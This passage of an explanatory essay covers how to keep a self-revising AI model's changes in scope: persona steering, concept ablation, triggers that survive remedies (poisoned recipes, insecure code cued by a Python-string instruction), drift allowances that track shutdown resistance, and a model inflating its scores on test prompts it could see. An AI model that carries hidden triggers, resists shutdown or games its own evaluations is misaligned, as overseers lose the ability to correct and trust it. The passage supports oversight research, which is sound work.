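The added examples made up only 5% of the training data, so they required little extra computing. The harder requirement is a set of models that have already gone wrong in a known way. Researchers can easily make such models by training them on bad medical advice, but for the leaflet revision, the developer would first have to guess what might spread, such as contempt for caution, and then train models that show it.

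### Adding or removing a trait during training

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed steering during training. The developer adds the persona vector for "evil" to the model's activations during training, then stops adding it when training ends. As with inoculation prompting, the bad answers are already likely during training, so there is less pressure on the weights to shift toward producing them.

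In the table, steering did best at stopping the spread, but it also removed about a third of the lesson, and it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, while training with the "evil" direction added at the strength used for fine-tuning lowered it to 38%. In the same test, the score was only three points lower with the KL penalty than with ordinary training, and mixing in ordinary data did not lower it at all.

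Subtracting a persona direction during training can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%. They suggest that the model compensated for the subtraction. The result comes from one small model with a single run per condition. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the unwanted direction, but according to Nadaf the trait came back along other directions.

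A third approach, which Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call concept ablation fine-tuning, removes directions from the activations throughout training so that the model can't use them. Nadaf reports that it cut misalignment about tenfold, but that the developer can find the directions only by comparing the original model with a copy that has already become misaligned. A self-revision would therefore require training once without protection, finding out what spread, and then training again.

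Nadaf avoided that first run by taking the directions from the untouched model. Removing the persona subspace stopped the spread, but it also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf had decided beforehand that a drop of more than 0.05 would count as a failure.

The two results are not independent, because both come from the same judge's alignment scores. Anything that makes all the answers more aligned will also make the model appear not to have learned bad advice. A harmless lesson survived the same removal intact, scoring 1.000, but for the same reason Nadaf doesn't count this as separate evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a well-meant lesson would survive.

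In a gentler version, whose cost is easier to interpret, Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along directions shared by several misaligned models. This only slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. But its preference for convincing answers when asked to portray a capable wrongdoer fell from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale, while blocking random directions left it at 9.56. A novelist may well want such a portrayal, and the reason for revising the leaflet doesn't apply to novels, so a method meant to prevent spillover can also cause it.

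### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

A defence can also appear to work because the tests don't resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

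The same pattern appeared when the two kinds of data were unrelated. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the instruction and 22.3% of the time with it. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 31.2%.

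Further training on good conversations worked better but did not remove all the misalignment. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Inoculation also left triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained under an instruction to be malicious gave misaligned answers when a new system prompt told them only to be truth-seeking.

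In a self-revision, the model trains on its own answers, which may help. Dubiński and colleagues taught models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculating instruction in the training prompts. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, the researchers saw no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. Under the exact training instruction, it still gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The benefit was also large for DeepSeek-V3.1, but not for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

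These remedies are still worth using because they lower the rate of misaligned answers even when the trigger is present. But a bound measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for others. If the developer mixes ordinary conversations into the leaflet data and then measures a divergence of 0.02 nats on ordinary prompts, the assistant might still hand over a private address to someone who asks in the style of a dose question. A developer who reports a bound should therefore say which kinds of prompts it covers.

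### An acceptance rule for the leaflet revision

Since no training method guarantees a small change everywhere, the developer needs a rule for rejecting a revision that went too far. For the leaflet assistant, which may revise itself many times, the rule could work as follows:

1. Before the first revision, reviewers set an allowance for each behaviour outside the scope. It limits the total change from the original model, in either direction, over the whole series of revisions.
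2. After each revision, they test the new version on fresh prompts and calculate the largest change that the results still allow.
3. They accept the revision only if answers improved throughout the scope and every calculated change is within its allowance.
4. If any change exceeds its allowance, the developer restores the previous weights.
5. If behaviour changed on prompts whose scope is in dispute, the revision waits until people have read the old and new answers and decided what the reason covers.

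The next table applies the rule to three revisions, with invented figures. Each figure is the largest change from the original model, in percentage points, that is consistent with the test results.

| Behaviour | Allowance | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a user track down a former partner | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Resists shutdown | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Uses bullet points | 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

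The reviewers reject the third revision because of its results on shutdown. If they had compared it only with the second version, they might have seen a change of about 0.4 points and let it through. They would reject it even if the true change were 0.7 points, because their results can't rule out 1.2. With more test questions, they might have accepted it.

Hamm and Zhang (2026) prove in *TAME* that rules of this kind limit the total loss. If each version may score at most η below the original in any category, and every score is accurate to within ε, then no category ever falls more than η + 2ε below its true starting level. The error counts twice because the original's score and the new version's score can both be wrong. With a tolerance of two points and scores accurate to half a point, no category can lose more than three points, however many revisions the developer accepts. A limit measured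 from the previous version gives no such guarantee, because the losses can add up.

They tested the rules on loops in which a model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt. In simulations where improving one skill often damaged another, some skill fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs when the limit was measured from the previous version, but in under 1% when it was measured from the start. In a smaller experiment with a real model and six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problem, 13 of 30 runs lost a skill under rules based only on the average score. In all 13, the average was above its starting level when the loss appeared, and the skill had recovered by the end of the run. Testing only the final prompt would have missed every loss, although users would have used the damaged versions.

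The rule that Hamm and Zhang tested limits only drops in a score, since a higher score on arithmetic is always welcome. The rule for the leaflet assistant also has to limit unexpected improvements, because the locality test counts them too. Hamm and Zhang's experiments changed prompts rather than weights, and they point out that the guarantee covers only the categories that somebody measures.

### Luck, repeated attempts and used-up allowances

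A developer who keeps retraining a rejected revision will eventually get a version that passes by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing each test, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is about 40%. The remedy is again to divide the 5% among all the attempts, including the failed ones, so that the total chance stays within 5%.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) uses such an error budget to limit the chance that a self-modifying system *ever* accepts a change that isn't an improvement. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than a set tolerance. This weaker guarantee leaves more room for useful updates. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of the updates that a simple keep-if-better rule accepted made the system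 worse. Under their rule the figure was 2.78%, and the final scores were also higher.

The stricter guarantee suits shutdown behaviour, where even one bad revision is unacceptable, while the weaker one would be enough for the use of bullet points. Both methods track a single score, so the leaflet reviewers would have to apply them to each behaviour separately. Otherwise, better leaflet answers could offset worse behaviour elsewhere.

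The model must not see the test prompts either, because it writes its own revisions. When Hamm and Zhang let a model see the small test set used to decide whether to keep its edits, its apparent improvement was 6.8 points larger than its real one. Hiding the questions reduced the gap only to 4.6 points, because choosing the best of many versions on a few questions favours versions that scored well by luck. With four times as many questions, the gap almost disappeared. Writing fresh questions for each revision avoids the problem but takes more work.

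Strict guarantees need a lot of data. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, a rule strict enough for the full guarantee accepted one edit in 18,000 runs when it had 100 questions per category. With 20,000 questions per category and moderate conflict between skills, it achieved 86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement. Reviewers will probably collect that much data for only a few dangerous behaviours and accept rougher limits on the rest.

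A total allowance for drift also runs out. If ordinary drift moves resistance to shutdown by 0.4 points per revision, an allowance of one point permits two revisions and blocks the third, however good it is. The developer can then go back to the original weights and train all the accepted revisions together, which may cause less drift than training them one at a time. Or people can examine the latest version thoroughly and adopt it as the new starting point. Someone other than the model should make that decision deliberately, because an allowance that resets automatically doesn't limit total drift.

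Editing the weights to remove the unwanted change is less promising. Nadaf tried three such edits on misaligned models, and none removed the problem. After one of them, about 97% of the persona direction re-formed in the part of the network the edit had cleared. When a revision fails, it is therefore safer to restore the earlier weights than to edit the revised ones.

### Keeping the revision in writing

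The developer could also leave the weights unchanged and instruct the model in the system prompt to tell adults plainly what a public document says, unless something in the conversation gives a reason not to. Such an instruction is easy to read and undo, and it can include exceptions.

But an instruction has side effects while it is in force. Hunter and colleagues found that, relative to the intended change, these are about as large as the side effects of fine-tuning. They can also be abrupt. In one run of Hamm and Zhang's experiment, a single rewrite of the prompt raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% but lowered accuracy on simple geometry from 29% to 8%.

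The side effects of instructions are at least easier to predict. In Hunter and colleagues' study, the effects of a system prompt in one model correlated at 0.83 with its effects in another, compared with 0.71 for fine-tuning. A developer can also test an instruction without a training run, or include it only in conversations about public documents. The second option requires a filter to recognise those conversations, which adds its own errors. A written revision needs the same acceptance rule as a trained one, but it is a sensible first step because the developer can find side effects, such as a greater willingness to help a stalker, before changing any weights.

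### Bounds that block warranted changes

The strongest objection to all these limits is that they can stop a model from applying a good reason where it ought to apply. A penalty for moving away from the old model, or a limit on a behaviour's rate, applies whether or not the reason supports the change. A strict limit on changes in coding behaviour would have ruled out OpenAI's training on health conversations, which made a model less likely to cheat on programming tasks.

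Restricting the penalty to prompts outside the scope answers only part of the objection. The network may represent questions about a court's fee and a judge's home address similarly, so a penalty that preserves the answer about the address could also limit the intended change in the answer about the fee. Developers can measure this effect by training the revision twice, once with the penalty and once without. If the assistant states court fees plainly 85% of the time without the penalty and 50% with it, the penalty has blocked 35 percentage points of warranted change. Developers could then lower λ or add some court-fee answers to the training data.

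Acceptance rules can also reduce how much the model improves. In the experiment with a real model, the keep-if-better rule raised average accuracy by 44 points, and the rule with limits measured from the start raised it by 37. Giving up seven points may be worthwhile if the model never loses a skill along the way, but it isn't if the limits protect behaviours that don't matter. The limits should therefore be tight for matters such as shutdown and loose for tone or formatting. Disputed prompts should be left out of the penalty so that training doesn't commit the model to one answer on questions people still disagree about.

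None of these adjustments helps if the scope is wrong. If reviewers wrongly label court fees as outside the scope, the penalty will preserve the condescension the assistant set out to correct, and the acceptance rule will reject any version that corrects it.
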